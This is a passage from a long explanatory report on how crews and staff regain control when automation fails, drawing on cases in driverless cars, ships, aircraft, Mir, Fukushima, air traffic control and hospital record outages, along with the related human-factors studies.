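Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had programmed its cars to do the same. It said in a blog post three days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

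These employees normally advise the cars rather than drive them. As Waymo described it in 2024, a car in a confusing situation can send an employee a question with its camera views, and the employee answers or suggests a path. The car stays in control and can reject the suggestion, which reverses the usual roles of person and machine.

The power cut exposed a weakness in relying on people to help the cars. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and in different places, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. In a power cut, many cars need help at once, so a small staff may not keep up.

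Even a modest excess of questions soon causes long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 20 questions a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If the cars stopped sending questions about the easiest fifth of cases, only 20 would arrive each minute and no backlog would form.

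Waymo chose roughly that remedy. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was smaller, and would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This supports the case for letting machines act, since the cars handled thousands of junctions and much of the trouble came from waiting for people. However, the figures are Waymo's own, and the company did not say how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a person's answer. The figures also don't show how often people prevented a mistake, which anyone would need to know before removing the check.

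The power cut also showed that a stop that is safe for one car can be bad for a city when many cars do the same. A single car waiting with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, but dozens of them at busy junctions slow down everybody, including the fire engines and police responding to the blackout. A company therefore has to test its fallback plan on the whole fleet at once.

### Fewer people on board

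Some companies want to take people off ships and out of cockpits, which would leave fewer people for an AI to advise. In 2018 the IMO defined four degrees of autonomy for ships. In the first, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated help. In the second, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers stay aboard, ready to take over. In the third, people control the ship remotely with nobody aboard. In the fourth, the ship makes its own decisions, also with nobody aboard.

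The third degree, a remotely controlled ship with nobody aboard, is in one way the most exposed to a broken link. A ship with seafarers aboard can hand them control, and a fully autonomous ship is designed to operate alone, but a remotely controlled ship has no crew once its connection fails. It therefore needs some ability to act by itself when nobody can supervise it. MUNIN, an EU-funded project that designed an uncrewed bulk carrier between 2012 and 2015, prepared "fail-to-safe" responses for when the ship had a problem it could not solve and could not reach the control centre ashore. In open water a ship may be able to drift safely for hours. Drifting is dangerous close to rocks with the wind blowing towards them, and a remotely controlled ship should perhaps not be there without a second, independent link.

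Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. An EASA study published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots on duty. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have no colleague to catch a mistake. A cockpit that could fly and land safely by itself would answer part of this objection, but to serve as the pilot's backup it would have to act rather than only advise.

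### When each option fits

The right choice depends mostly on how soon harm could occur, whether the system can stop safely, and whether anyone on site can tell what is happening without the system's help. The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases above.

| Situation | Time before harm | Safe way to stop | Someone on the spot who can sense | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
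| Planning flights before departure | Often hours | Yes, aircraft can wait at the gate | Yes | Advise or switch off |
| Ship in open water with an officer on watch | Minutes to hours | Usually | Yes | Advise |
| Drone beyond its pilot's sight | Until fuel or battery runs low | Only by landing | No | Act within limits |
| Driverless car in traffic | Seconds | Usually, though it may block the road | No driver | Act within limits, then stop |
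| Aircraft about to collide | Seconds | No | The crew, but with little time to judge | Follow the device |

Switching off works best where a pause does little harm. If a planning tool like SMART switches off before departure, the operation loses only some efficiency, but if an autopilot switches off in a storm, the crew must take over urgently. Acting within limits suits a machine that has reliable sensors of its own and a plan that other people know about.

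Ships and aircraft can also move from one row to another within an hour. An AI might reasonably keep steering in open water for a while after losing contact, but it would have to call the officer well before the coast, because a person needs time to get ready. If it calls only when rocks are two minutes away, the officer won't have time to use their authority.

Advice is the best choice only if the person can check it. Even on the bridge, an officer in thick fog with a failed receiver and no working radar can sense very little. On a clear night near a lighthouse, the same officer can find the ship's position without the AI if someone has kept a compass ready for taking bearings and the officer remembers how to use it.

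## How crews rebuild their picture from direct observation, and how long it takes

An officer can take a compass bearing on a lighthouse in a minute or two. Rebuilding everything the officer knew before the satellite receiver failed takes much longer, because after finding the ship's position, the officer still has to decide where to steer, when to slow down and which other ships to watch.

According to Bainbridge, an operator who has been running a plant remembers mostly conclusions rather than raw readings. These include predictions about what the process will do and decisions about how to respond. For example, the operator might know that a vessel's temperature is rising slowly, that the vessel will need cooling in twenty minutes and that the spare pump is away for repair, without recalling the exact temperature.

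This running picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take over, to get a feel for the process. They usually had working instruments, a colleague to ask and a plant in good order. Someone who takes over after a failure may have none of these. She concluded that an operator who must act quickly can use only minimal information, and can't draw on a wide knowledge of the plant until they have had time to check and think.

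### The order of recovery

A crew that loses an automation link has to notice the loss and stabilise the situation. It then has to find a source of information independent of the failed system, read raw values from it, cross-check them, form an explanation and predict what will happen next. Crews often go back a step, but the order matters because a crew that starts by looking for an explanation may lose control while it thinks.

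Noticing the failure can take longer than all the other steps combined. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* never noticed that the ship had lost its satellite signal, and it ran aground more than 33 hours later. Recovery times measured from an alarm don't include this step.

Stabilising means making the situation safe enough to leave alone for a while. A ship's officer can slow down or turn towards deeper water, and a pilot can hold a steady attitude and engine power. Bainbridge wrote of "buying time" with manual responses that people have practised until they can do them without thinking. This works only if they practise often on a realistic simulator, and if the trainers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every kind. For failures that do harm within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be enough. If that was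 impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

Pilots disagree about what stabilising requires. *Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with 23 airline pilots about times when they were surprised or confused. A common rule was to take over and fly by hand when the automation was confusing. Another was to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation before acting. Several pilots warned that the effort of flying by hand leaves less for talking to the other pilot. Airlines also generally tell crews to use automation as much as possible. The rules are easier to reconcile if the crew takes manual control only when the automation is steering the aircraft badly, because an autopilot that still holds height and heading gives them time to think.

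The crew then needs manual sensing, which means getting information without the automated system, through their own senses or simple instruments they read directly. Bainbridge repeated two engineers' suggestion that control rooms show the main process information on directly wired displays and the finer detail on the computer. Operators would still have the essential readings if the computer failed, and they would already be using those displays every day. A person who has practised only with computer screens may struggle with anything else in an emergency.

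### Half an hour without a satellite position

Suppose a ship making 12 knots loses its satellite position. After 30 minutes of dead reckoning, the officer marks the ship 6 nautical miles further along its course. The speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 knot, and there may be an unknown current of 1 knot. Over half an hour, these would cause errors of 0.25 and 0.5 nautical mile. If both act in the same direction, the ship is 0.75 nautical mile, or nearly 1,400 metres, from the mark on the chart, and the possible error grows by another 1.5 nautical miles each hour.

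The officer now sees a lighthouse 3 nautical miles away and takes a bearing that is wrong by 1 degree. The sideways error is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

5,556 metres × 0.01746 = about 97 metres

That error is about one-fourteenth of the possible error in the reckoned position, but the officer can't detect error along the bearing line from a single bearing. If they take a second bearing, on a mark also 3 miles away and roughly at right angles to the first, the two lines cross within about 140 metres of the ship's true position, even if both bearings are a degree out.

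The fix also helps the officer predict where the ship will be. Suppose it shows the ship 0.4 mile east of its reckoned position after half an hour. The current and the speed error have combined to carry the ship east at 0.8 knot, and the officer can allow for the same drift over the next half hour. The officer has recovered part of the third level of situation awareness, but only until the tide turns or the ship leaves that current.

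A single fix soon goes out of date. Suppose the officer wants to know the position to within a quarter of a nautical mile (463 metres) and starts with an error of 140 metres, which leaves a margin of 323 metres. If the officer makes no allowance for drift, the error can grow at 1.5 knots, or about 46 metres a minute, so a new fix is needed about every seven minutes. If taking and plotting the bearings takes two minutes, fixing the position takes more than a quarter of the officer's time. A cautious officer near the coast would probably slow down or call a second person to the bridge.

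### Crews that expect to lose the satellites

Many navigators now have to do this for real. A hostile transmitter can jam the weak signals from navigation satellites by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and analysts suspected spoofing after examining its tracking data. The following month, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the ship-tracking company Windward counted interference with nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf. Interference returned to those waters when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A month earlier, countries around the Baltic and North Seas had warned of interference there too, and called for ships and crews that could navigate safely when satellite signals are lost.

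Near a coast, officers can replace the satellite position with visual bearings and radar distances. A radar distance and a compass bearing to the same lighthouse are enough to fix the ship's position. Officers can also lay the radar picture over the electronic chart to see whether the coastlines match, and compare the depth under the ship with the charted depth. In the open ocean they can take bearings only on the sun and stars, but there is usually more room for error.

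It is harder to know which equipment shares the fault. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System, and those positions normally come from satellite receivers. An officer in a jammed area may therefore also see false positions for other ships, and has to rely on radar and lookouts to avoid a collision. Comparing the chart with a second satellite receiver proves little, because spoofing can affect both.

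Airliners have more backups. Their inertial systems estimate position from the aircraft's own accelerations without an outside signal, though the estimate may drift by a mile or two an hour. Ground radio beacons can correct it. Before entering an affected area, crews check that these sources agree, and on some aircraft they stop the flight computer from using satellite data. Spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock. It can set off a false warning of high ground as well, because the warning system compares the satellite position with a stored map. The pilot then has to decide within seconds whether to believe an alarm that is usually right. In some aircraft the false data also corrupts the inertial position, so a crew that doesn't know its equipment may pick a backup that is already wrong.

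Accounts of such events can exaggerate how primitive the fallback was. An aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, landed at Plovdiv in Bulgaria on 31 August 2025. Early reports said that jamming had forced the pilots to circle for an hour and use paper maps. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, found that the flight took only nine minutes longer than planned and that the aircraft's transmitted data indicated good satellite signals throughout. Plovdiv also had a conventional radio landing system that does not need satellites.

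### Judging a spin by the stars

Prepared crews choose their backup sources in advance, but the crew of the Russian space station Mir had to improvise. On 25 June 1997 its commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. The radar that normally measured the distance was off, so he had to judge the approach from a television picture in which the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows. Foale had a handheld laser rangefinder but couldn't use it until someone spotted the ship. The ship hit the station and punctured its Spektr module.

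The crew cut through cables to close the hatch and save their air, which also cut off the power from Spektr's solar panels. The collision had left the station spinning. Foale held his thumb up to a window, watched how the stars moved past it and estimated a spin of about one degree per second. The crew radioed his estimate to the ground. Controllers fired the station's engines based on it, and the spin largely stopped.

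A thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees of sky, so a star that takes two seconds to pass behind it is moving at about one degree per second. A star close to the axis of the spin would hardly move, so the observer has to choose a window that faces well away from the axis. Observing the stars did not depend on anything that had failed, and the crew could look again after the engines had fired to see whether the correction had worked.

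The estimate helped stop the spin, but the remaining solar panels still did not point at the Sun. The batteries ran down, and the crew later had to turn the station with the engines of their Soyuz capsule. Manual sensing had failed about an hour before the estimate, when nobody could find the approaching cargo ship in time. It worked for the spin because the stars are always there and a rough answer was good enough.

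### A gauge that ran on vehicle batteries

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the gauges in the control room for reactors 1 and 2 went dark. Workers collected batteries from vehicles on the site and wired them to the instruments. At 21:19 the revived gauge for reactor 1 showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. But according to later analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, the water had dropped below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier, and the fuel was already overheating and breaking down.

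The batteries worked, but the gauge gave a wrong reading because of how it measured the water level. It compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate reference column, which should stay full of water. If the full column has height H and the water in the reactor has height h, the pressure difference is proportional to H − h. The gauge converts this difference to a height and subtracts it from H to get h. If heat boils away a length x of the reference column, the height difference shrinks to H − x − h, and the gauge shows h + x, which is too high by the length of water missing from the column.

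If the column had lost 3 metres of water, for instance, a level 2.8 metres below the top of the fuel would appear as 20 centimetres above it. These figures are illustrative and ignore differences in water density, but the direction of the error is right. Although the gauge had a new power supply, heat from the damaged reactor was emptying the column, so the gauge overstated the water level by more as the reactor became more dangerous.

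Other evidence contradicted the water gauge that evening. By about 21:50 radiation had risen so much that the plant's managers barred staff from the reactor building. The decisive check came shortly before midnight, about two and a half hours after the misleading reading, when workers used a small generator to power a pressure gauge. It showed about 600 kilopascals in the vessel around the reactor, above the vessel's design limit. Soon afterwards the site's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to release the pressure. When workers recalibrated the water gauge in May, they found the level more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

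### Forming an explanation

An odd reading might come from a bad sensor or a real emergency, and the crew has to decide which. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, calls this sensemaking, in which people turn raw information into possible explanations for what they see. Stress quickly impairs sensemaking, which is another reason to stabilise first. The paper argues from earlier research and accidents, and reports no new experiment.

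An earlier simulator study shows how much the explanation can matter. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (2014), Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop gave ten crews of qualified Airbus A330 pilots a simulated transatlantic flight with a fuel leak. The automatic fuel management had also failed, which hid the leak, so the crews had to reason from the quantities in the tanks. Each session lasted 50 to 75 minutes and ended when the crew had no checks left to make and had announced where they would divert.

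The researchers then calculated how much fuel each crew would have had on landing. The best plan left 4,470 kilograms, while the worst fell 500 kilograms short, so the aircraft would have run out before reaching the runway. The leak took 1.5 kilograms a second, or 900 kilograms for every ten minutes a crew spent undecided while the leaking tank still held fuel. Crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could have leaked, and flew between 6% and 49% further than the shortest possible diversion.

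A crew in this position can subtract the fuel burned from the fuel at departure and compare the result with the fuel shown in the tanks. If the two differ, either fuel is escaping or a reading is wrong, and it is safer to assume a leak until something rules it out. The better crews in the study compared their expectations with other sources and planned for the worst case. Weaker crews reset the computers several times, blamed them for the readings or hoped that the problem would go away. Some worked through checklists, believing these would eventually reveal the fault, and in doing so changed the fuel system in ways that made it harder to understand. Mohrmann and colleagues identified these habits by comparing ten crews, so the better crews' habits may accompany good results without causing them.

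When an Air Transat A330 leaked fuel in August 2001, its crew at first suspected a computer error. They then opened a valve that fed fuel from the good side of the aircraft to the leaking one. Both engines stopped over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

### What the Man4Gen crews did with their time

The fuel study ran alongside Man4Gen, an EU-funded project from 2012 to 2016 on how airline crews go from monitoring an aircraft to controlling it. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, analyses two of the project's simulator experiments. In the first, 12 crews, each flying a simulated Boeing 747, broke off a landing in strong wind. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike destroyed one engine and damaged two more.

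The heading fault gave little trouble. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, and the others noticed fairly quickly that the aircraft was not turning as they had asked. The engines were harder, and the crews handled them very differently. One crew alternated between checking and acting, and made enough time for both. Industry experts credited it with 71% of the actions they wanted to see. Another acted at once and turned early towards the runway, which left it too little time to think, and it scored 14%. A third discussed the engines at length without deciding anything, and scored 29%.

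In the second experiment, ten Airbus A330 crews took off from Amsterdam and had an engine overheat, then a lightning strike that affected the thrust controls, while a storm approached the airport. Woltjer and colleagues compared the crews that returned to Amsterdam with those that diverted to Brussels. In the five minutes after the crews decided to abandon the flight, planning made up 76% of the Brussels crews' activity and 52% of the Amsterdam crews'. Several Amsterdam crews had worked out their current situation but became absorbed in the engines and the descent and did not think far enough ahead, so bad weather at the airport surprised them.

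The experts rated the Brussels crews higher, but one of the six items they scored was the decision not to land at Amsterdam, so the comparison is partly circular. The experiments also recorded what crews did and how experts judged it, but did not measure how long a crew took to regain situation awareness.

Man4Gen tried to teach crews the better pattern. In *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2017) tested a strategy in which crews first stabilise the flight path, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan. They then identify the problem, act on it and plan for the longer term, repeating these three steps as they learn more. Common cockpit methods go to diagnosis much sooner. Of 14 Airbus crews, seven learned the strategy in a two-hour session with a practice flight and a reference card, four had similar training and an extra display of risks,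 and three had neither the training nor the display.

Training alone did not produce the intended behaviour, and crews sometimes did the opposite. Crews with the display put more effort into planning for what might go wrong. Across all 14 crews, those that settled urgent matters efficiently and then spent longer on uncertainties tended to perform better, but these links were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only three untrained crews, the experiment can't show that "stabilise first" helps or that it is wrong. It does suggest that two hours of training and a card are too little to change what experienced pilots do under pressure.

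### How quickly people catch up after an interruption

Experiments on simpler tasks give times in seconds. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) examines dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to hold a ship or drilling platform in place. The operator has little to do until the system fails and the vessel begins to drift, perhaps towards another platform.

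Twenty-two students, all new to the task, watched nine simulator readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. In half the trials, they turned away for about two minutes to do an unrelated task. A loud alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to disconnecting the vessel from its work. In half the trials, arrows on the screen marked the readings that had recently risen or fallen.

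Students took an average of 14.7 seconds to choose correctly when they had watched throughout, and 25.1 seconds after an interruption. The arrows helped more with accuracy than with speed.

| Condition | Correct responses | Time for a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds |

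The 2.5 seconds that the arrows saved are doubtful, because the difference was statistically significant only under a more lenient test, which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is much stronger. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay by saying that people returning to a task must remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed, and the arrows helped only with the second step. A note of the last decision and the reason for it might help people remember what they were doing.

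The times also cover only trials with correct answers. Without the arrows, interrupted students averaged 26.4 seconds in those trials, but they chose wrongly in the other 42%. The aid could help an operator return from a distraction, but it needs good sensor data and a working screen, so after a link breaks it might show nothing or mark changes that did not happen.

### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

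Driving research separates a first response from real control more clearly than most other research does. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond after an automated car signaled them to take over or a hazard appeared. In that time a driver can grip the wheel or press a pedal, but may not yet know what is in the next lane.

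Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, distinguish three levels of driving. The lowest is keeping the car steady at a suitable speed, the next is making judgements about traffic, such as when to change lane, and the highest is deciding on the route. Earlier experiments that they review suggest that drivers need less warning to resume the lower levels. In one from 2012, four seconds were generally enough for drivers to keep the car under control, but they timed their lane changes better when they had eight. In another, from 2014, drivers took up to 40 seconds to settle into stable control. Both results can be right because stable control is a stricter standard than keeping the car under control.

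Pampel and colleagues then tested 16 people in a simulator, warning them either 5 or 50 seconds before automation ended in a traffic jam. The drivers could not take over early, so everyone in a condition had the same notice. During half of the drives, they played a game on a tablet. Over the first minute of manual driving, they controlled their speed better and seemed more aware of the traffic after the longer warning, and also when they had not been playing. But their steering during the first ten seconds was worse when they had not been playing. The steering result may be chance with so few people, but it fits Wickens and Kessel's older finding that watching a machine steer prepares people poorly for feeling how it handles.

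### Why a time from one setting doesn't fit another

The times range from seconds to more than an hour, largely because researchers started and stopped the clock at different moments.

| Setting | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Request to take over, or hazard | First response | About 2.7 seconds on average |
| Automated car | Driver resumes control | Stable control | Up to 40 seconds |
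| Simulated dynamic positioning | Alarm, after an interruption | Correct choice of response | 25.1 seconds on average |
| Manually run process plant | Operator arrives | Operator takes over | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Simulated A330 with a fuel leak | Session begins | Checks exhausted and diversion announced | 50 to 75 minutes |

The plant operators were learning the state of a whole process, while the students had nine numbers and a set of rules in front of them. The A330 sessions included a period before the main failure, so the crews recovered in less time than the table suggests.

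Urgency also affects how long people take to respond. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in a second, while a ship at 12 knots covers about six. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Drivers may respond slowly in a calm situation simply because they see no reason to hurry, and in an emergency they may respond quickly before they understand what is happening.

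Most laboratory tasks also show the information on a screen, so their timings don't include how long it takes to obtain it. At Fukushima, the operators had no water level reading for reactor 1 for more than five and a half hours, apart from a short period in the afternoon, because somebody first had to find batteries and connect them. On a ship's bridge, the delay might come from a missing compass, a foggy window or an officer who has to look up how to plot a fix.

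Students in an experiment also differ from a working crew. Two minutes away from a task is short compared with a four-hour watch, and students who learned the rules that morning have no old habits to help or mislead them. A crew can divide the work, with one person flying or steering while the other looks for the fault, but its members may also disagree. In the Man4Gen experiments, the two pilots often assessed the same situation differently and had to resolve the difference before they could act together.

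Averages are a poor guide to how much warning a system should give, because the slow cases are the dangerous ones. Among the interrupted students without arrows, the average time to choose correctly was about 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6.6 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, an alarm that allowed 26 seconds would be too late for about half of them, and about one in 20 would need more than 37 seconds. Many trials also ended in a wrong choice.

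The general pattern probably carries over better than the numbers. People respond before they understand, they need longer after an absence, and they can work out the current situation without having considered what comes next. To measure these times on its own bridges, a shipping company could switch off the satellite receiver in open water without telling the watch officer, while another officer keeps track of the true position. The company could then time how long the watch officer takes to notice, to plot a reliable fix and to say where the ship will be in half an hour.

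## How much work paper records and voice can carry

A ship's officer who loses the satellite position has one ship to track, but an air traffic control centre or a hospital may have hundreds of flights or patients, too many for anyone to remember in detail. When the computer that stores those details fails, staff turn to paper and the telephone. Both are much slower, so a fallback that works for ten patients may fail with a hundred.

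### Paper strips in the control room

For decades, controllers have kept track of each flight on a flight strip, a slip of printed paper in a holder. *Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) describes four months spent with a team of controllers near Paris, including more than 100 hours of detailed observation, and compares eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands.

One of the strips is for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris Orly. The printer supplies the flight number, radar code, aircraft type, speed, requested height and the times the aircraft should pass a series of radio beacons. The controller adds the rest by hand. A downward arrow means the aircraft is descending. An underlined height means the pilot has agreed to it, and the underlining is the legal record of that agreement.

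Paper strips spare controllers from having to remember what each pilot has agreed to, because they can look down and check after an interruption. Controllers put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side, or hold a strip as a reminder to deal with that aircraft next. Colleagues can read the board without asking, and two people can write on different strips at once. When traffic is split between two desks, whoever picks up a strip is responsible for that aircraft, and everyone nearby can see who that is.

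A written strip also needs no power. When the printers broke down, which happened fairly often, controllers wrote the strips by hand. Paper can also serve a purpose nobody planned for. Ellerstrand (2024), a retired Swedish controller, recalls drone operators phoning for permission to enter restricted airspace before there was any procedure for it. The staff recorded the permissions on a blank sheet.

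Mackay concluded that nobody understood the strips well enough to simply remove them. But the study did not compare errors with and without strips, so it can't show whether paper is safer. Berndtsson and Normark (1999) studied the Copenhagen centre in *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*. They were more optimistic about computers, and thought further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways the existing tools helped controllers coordinate. A good electronic board might well do that on an ordinary day, but controllers would still lose it in a power cut.

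The Paris controllers used strips all day, so writing a few by hand hardly changed their work. Staff who see paper forms only during a failure lack this advantage, and some may never have learned to use them.

### What paper lacks

A strip shows only what somebody last printed or wrote on it. If the aircraft slows down, the times on the strip stay the same until a controller corrects them. No alarm sounds when two strips show aircraft at the same height over the same beacon, so somebody has to notice the conflict.

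People also write less when they are very busy. Mackay found that controllers wrote more in moderate traffic than under stress, when they kept writing to a minimum. Earlier French research cited by Mackay found that they wrote more as traffic increased. Both findings could be right if writing increases with traffic up to a point and then declines. In that case, the record would be least complete in heavy traffic, when a colleague would most need to rely on it.

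Staff can make a mistake each time they copy a record by hand, and a sheet of paper can be in only one place at a time. *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, quotes a senior doctor who guessed that staff could find a patient's paper record only 80 to 90% of the time at night, but could access the electronic record close to 100% of the time, even allowing for occasional half-hour failures. This is only one doctor's estimate, but it is a reminder that paper records also failed, for a few patients at a time.

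### Seven terminals for 800 flight plans an hour

On 28 August 2023, a busy bank holiday Monday, Britain lost the system that converts incoming flight plans and feeds them to the NAS, the flight data system that failed in 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, DVL, as Deauville in France. The software treated the two as the same place, calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut itself down as designed. The backup ran the same software and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

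Staff could still type flight plans directly into the NAS. In a busy hour the automatic system typically handled 700 to 800 plans, while staff at the seven available terminals could enter about 60, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. At the upper figure, the backlog grows like this:

backlog = (800 − 60) × hours = 740 × hours

The formula gives a backlog of 2,960 plans after four hours. Automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and resumed at 14:27, when the formula gives nearly 4,400. Typing in that many at 60 an hour would take about 73 hours, even if no new plans arrived. The real backlog was probably different, because airlines file fewer plans when they cancel flights but more changes when they look for other routes and times. A plan also stops mattering once its flight is over.

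The NAS held flight plans for the next four hours, so controllers did not run out of data at once. But flights change their routes, speeds and times, so the stored plans became less accurate from the first minute. Staff therefore used most of their typing capacity to update flights already in the air. According to NATS, their most urgent work came from neighbouring centres, which sent details of aircraft due to enter British airspace within 30 to 40 minutes.

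NATS reduced traffic in steps as the stored data ran out.

| From | Flights allowed per hour across the UK | Stored flight plans |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | About two and a half hours old |
| 12:30 | 60 | Almost used up |
| 13:00 | 30 | Used up |

The last limit was half the number of plans that staff could type in an hour. One likely reason is that a flight often needs more than one entry. If each flight needed its plan and one later correction, 60 entries would cover only 30 flights. The limits also did not apply to departures from outside Europe and its neighbours, and those flights needed entries too. Staff were still able to exempt 365 flights from the limits.

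NATS examined radar data, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety event caused by the failure. That is better evidence than a general assurance, although NATS was checking its own work. The failure mainly caused disruption. The review estimates that it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The review panel asked whether more typists would help. NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the seven busiest months, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. That spending would break even if a failure like this one happened every seven to nine years and the extra staff prevented its whole cost. But NATS expected so much typing to produce more errors. If, for example, one plan in 200 contained a mistake, typing 60 plans an hour would produce one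 bad plan about every three hours, while typing 640 would produce about three an hour. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a full manual substitute, and asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to delay restrictions and keep them small. Cutting traffic remained the main protection, as it was again in London in 2026.

### What replaces a hospital's computers

Hospitals keep notes, prescriptions and test results in an electronic health record. On 13 January 2026, a hardware fault cut off parts of this system at hospitals in southern New Zealand for most of the day. According to RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage*, clinicians could not use the applications that track patients' medicines and when the next dose is due, or the ones holding X-rays, blood results and notes.

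Another outage that month affected hospitals in Auckland and Northland for about 12 hours. A staff memo, quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Massive IT outage at North Island hospitals blamed on govt cuts*, gave instructions for working without the computers. The first three fallbacks in this table come from the memo, and the fourth from New Zealand care homes that lost their medication system. The last column lists typical losses, which vary between systems.

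| Normal method | Fallback | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient list on a screen | Whiteboard and paper tracking forms | A view of the same list from elsewhere in the hospital |
| Printed label on a blood tube | Handwritten label | An automatic match between tube and patient |
| Test result sent to the record | Phone call, then a paper copy by pneumatic tube | Automatic warnings and a chart of earlier results |
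| Electronic medication chart | Paper chart, often with a second person checking | Allergy warnings and reminders of the next dose |

The memo asked staff writing labels by hand to be "super careful". Care prevents some errors, but much less reliably than a machine that compares every tube with every order.

Telephones also have limited capacity. Suppose a laboratory produces 200 results an hour and each call takes 90 seconds, including time for the listener to read the result back. Phoning every result would occupy five callers and five listeners full time. If the laboratory phones only the most urgent tenth and sends the rest on paper, one person can make the calls in half of each hour. Wards also ring to ask where their results are, which ties up the same lines. Clinical Laboratory News advises laboratories to send everyone a short message that results will be late, because this can prevent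 many of those calls.

A phone call leaves no record unless somebody writes it down, and it usually informs only one person. A nurse who takes a call at a desk, for example, may be the only person on the ward who knows the result. Controllers in the Paris control room partly avoided this by speaking on the phone so that the colleague beside them could hear.

A blank form also contains nothing about the patient's condition before the failure. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes how a London intensive care unit prepared for this. Staff could open an offline copy of each patient's chart on any networked computer, or print it from designated backup machines if the whole network failed. During an unplanned eight-hour outage, the plan allowed the unit to move to paper and keep working. But because the network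 failed only in patches, staff took longer to work out what had gone wrong.

### Assurances and measurements

Health New Zealand said that patient care continued safely during the Auckland and Northland outage. The Public Service Association, a union that was campaigning against cuts to the agency's digital staff, described "complete chaos". Each had a reason to describe the night as it did, and neither published a count of delays or errors. Both accounts could be true, since staff can keep patients safe in chaotic conditions by working much harder.

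In October 2026, computers went down around noon at more than 12 hospitals run by Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, and staff used paper forms until systems began to return that night. The organisation said care had continued except for some elective outpatient procedures, according to WHDH (2026), a Boston television station. But one woman told the station that her husband, who was recovering from surgery, was still occupying a hospital bed because staff could not complete the electronic documents for his transfer to a recovery centre.

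Delay is the best-established effect of earlier outages. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared paper records from outages at two American hospitals with normal operations. Laboratory results took 62% longer on average during the outages, though the exact figure is uncertain because inconsistencies in the paper records left the data incomplete.

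Other studies also find that work slows down or gets harder. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019) followed three Swedish emergency departments through 96 hours without their record system, 48 of them unplanned, in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*. Staff reported a heavier workload, but the effect on crowding varied between departments.

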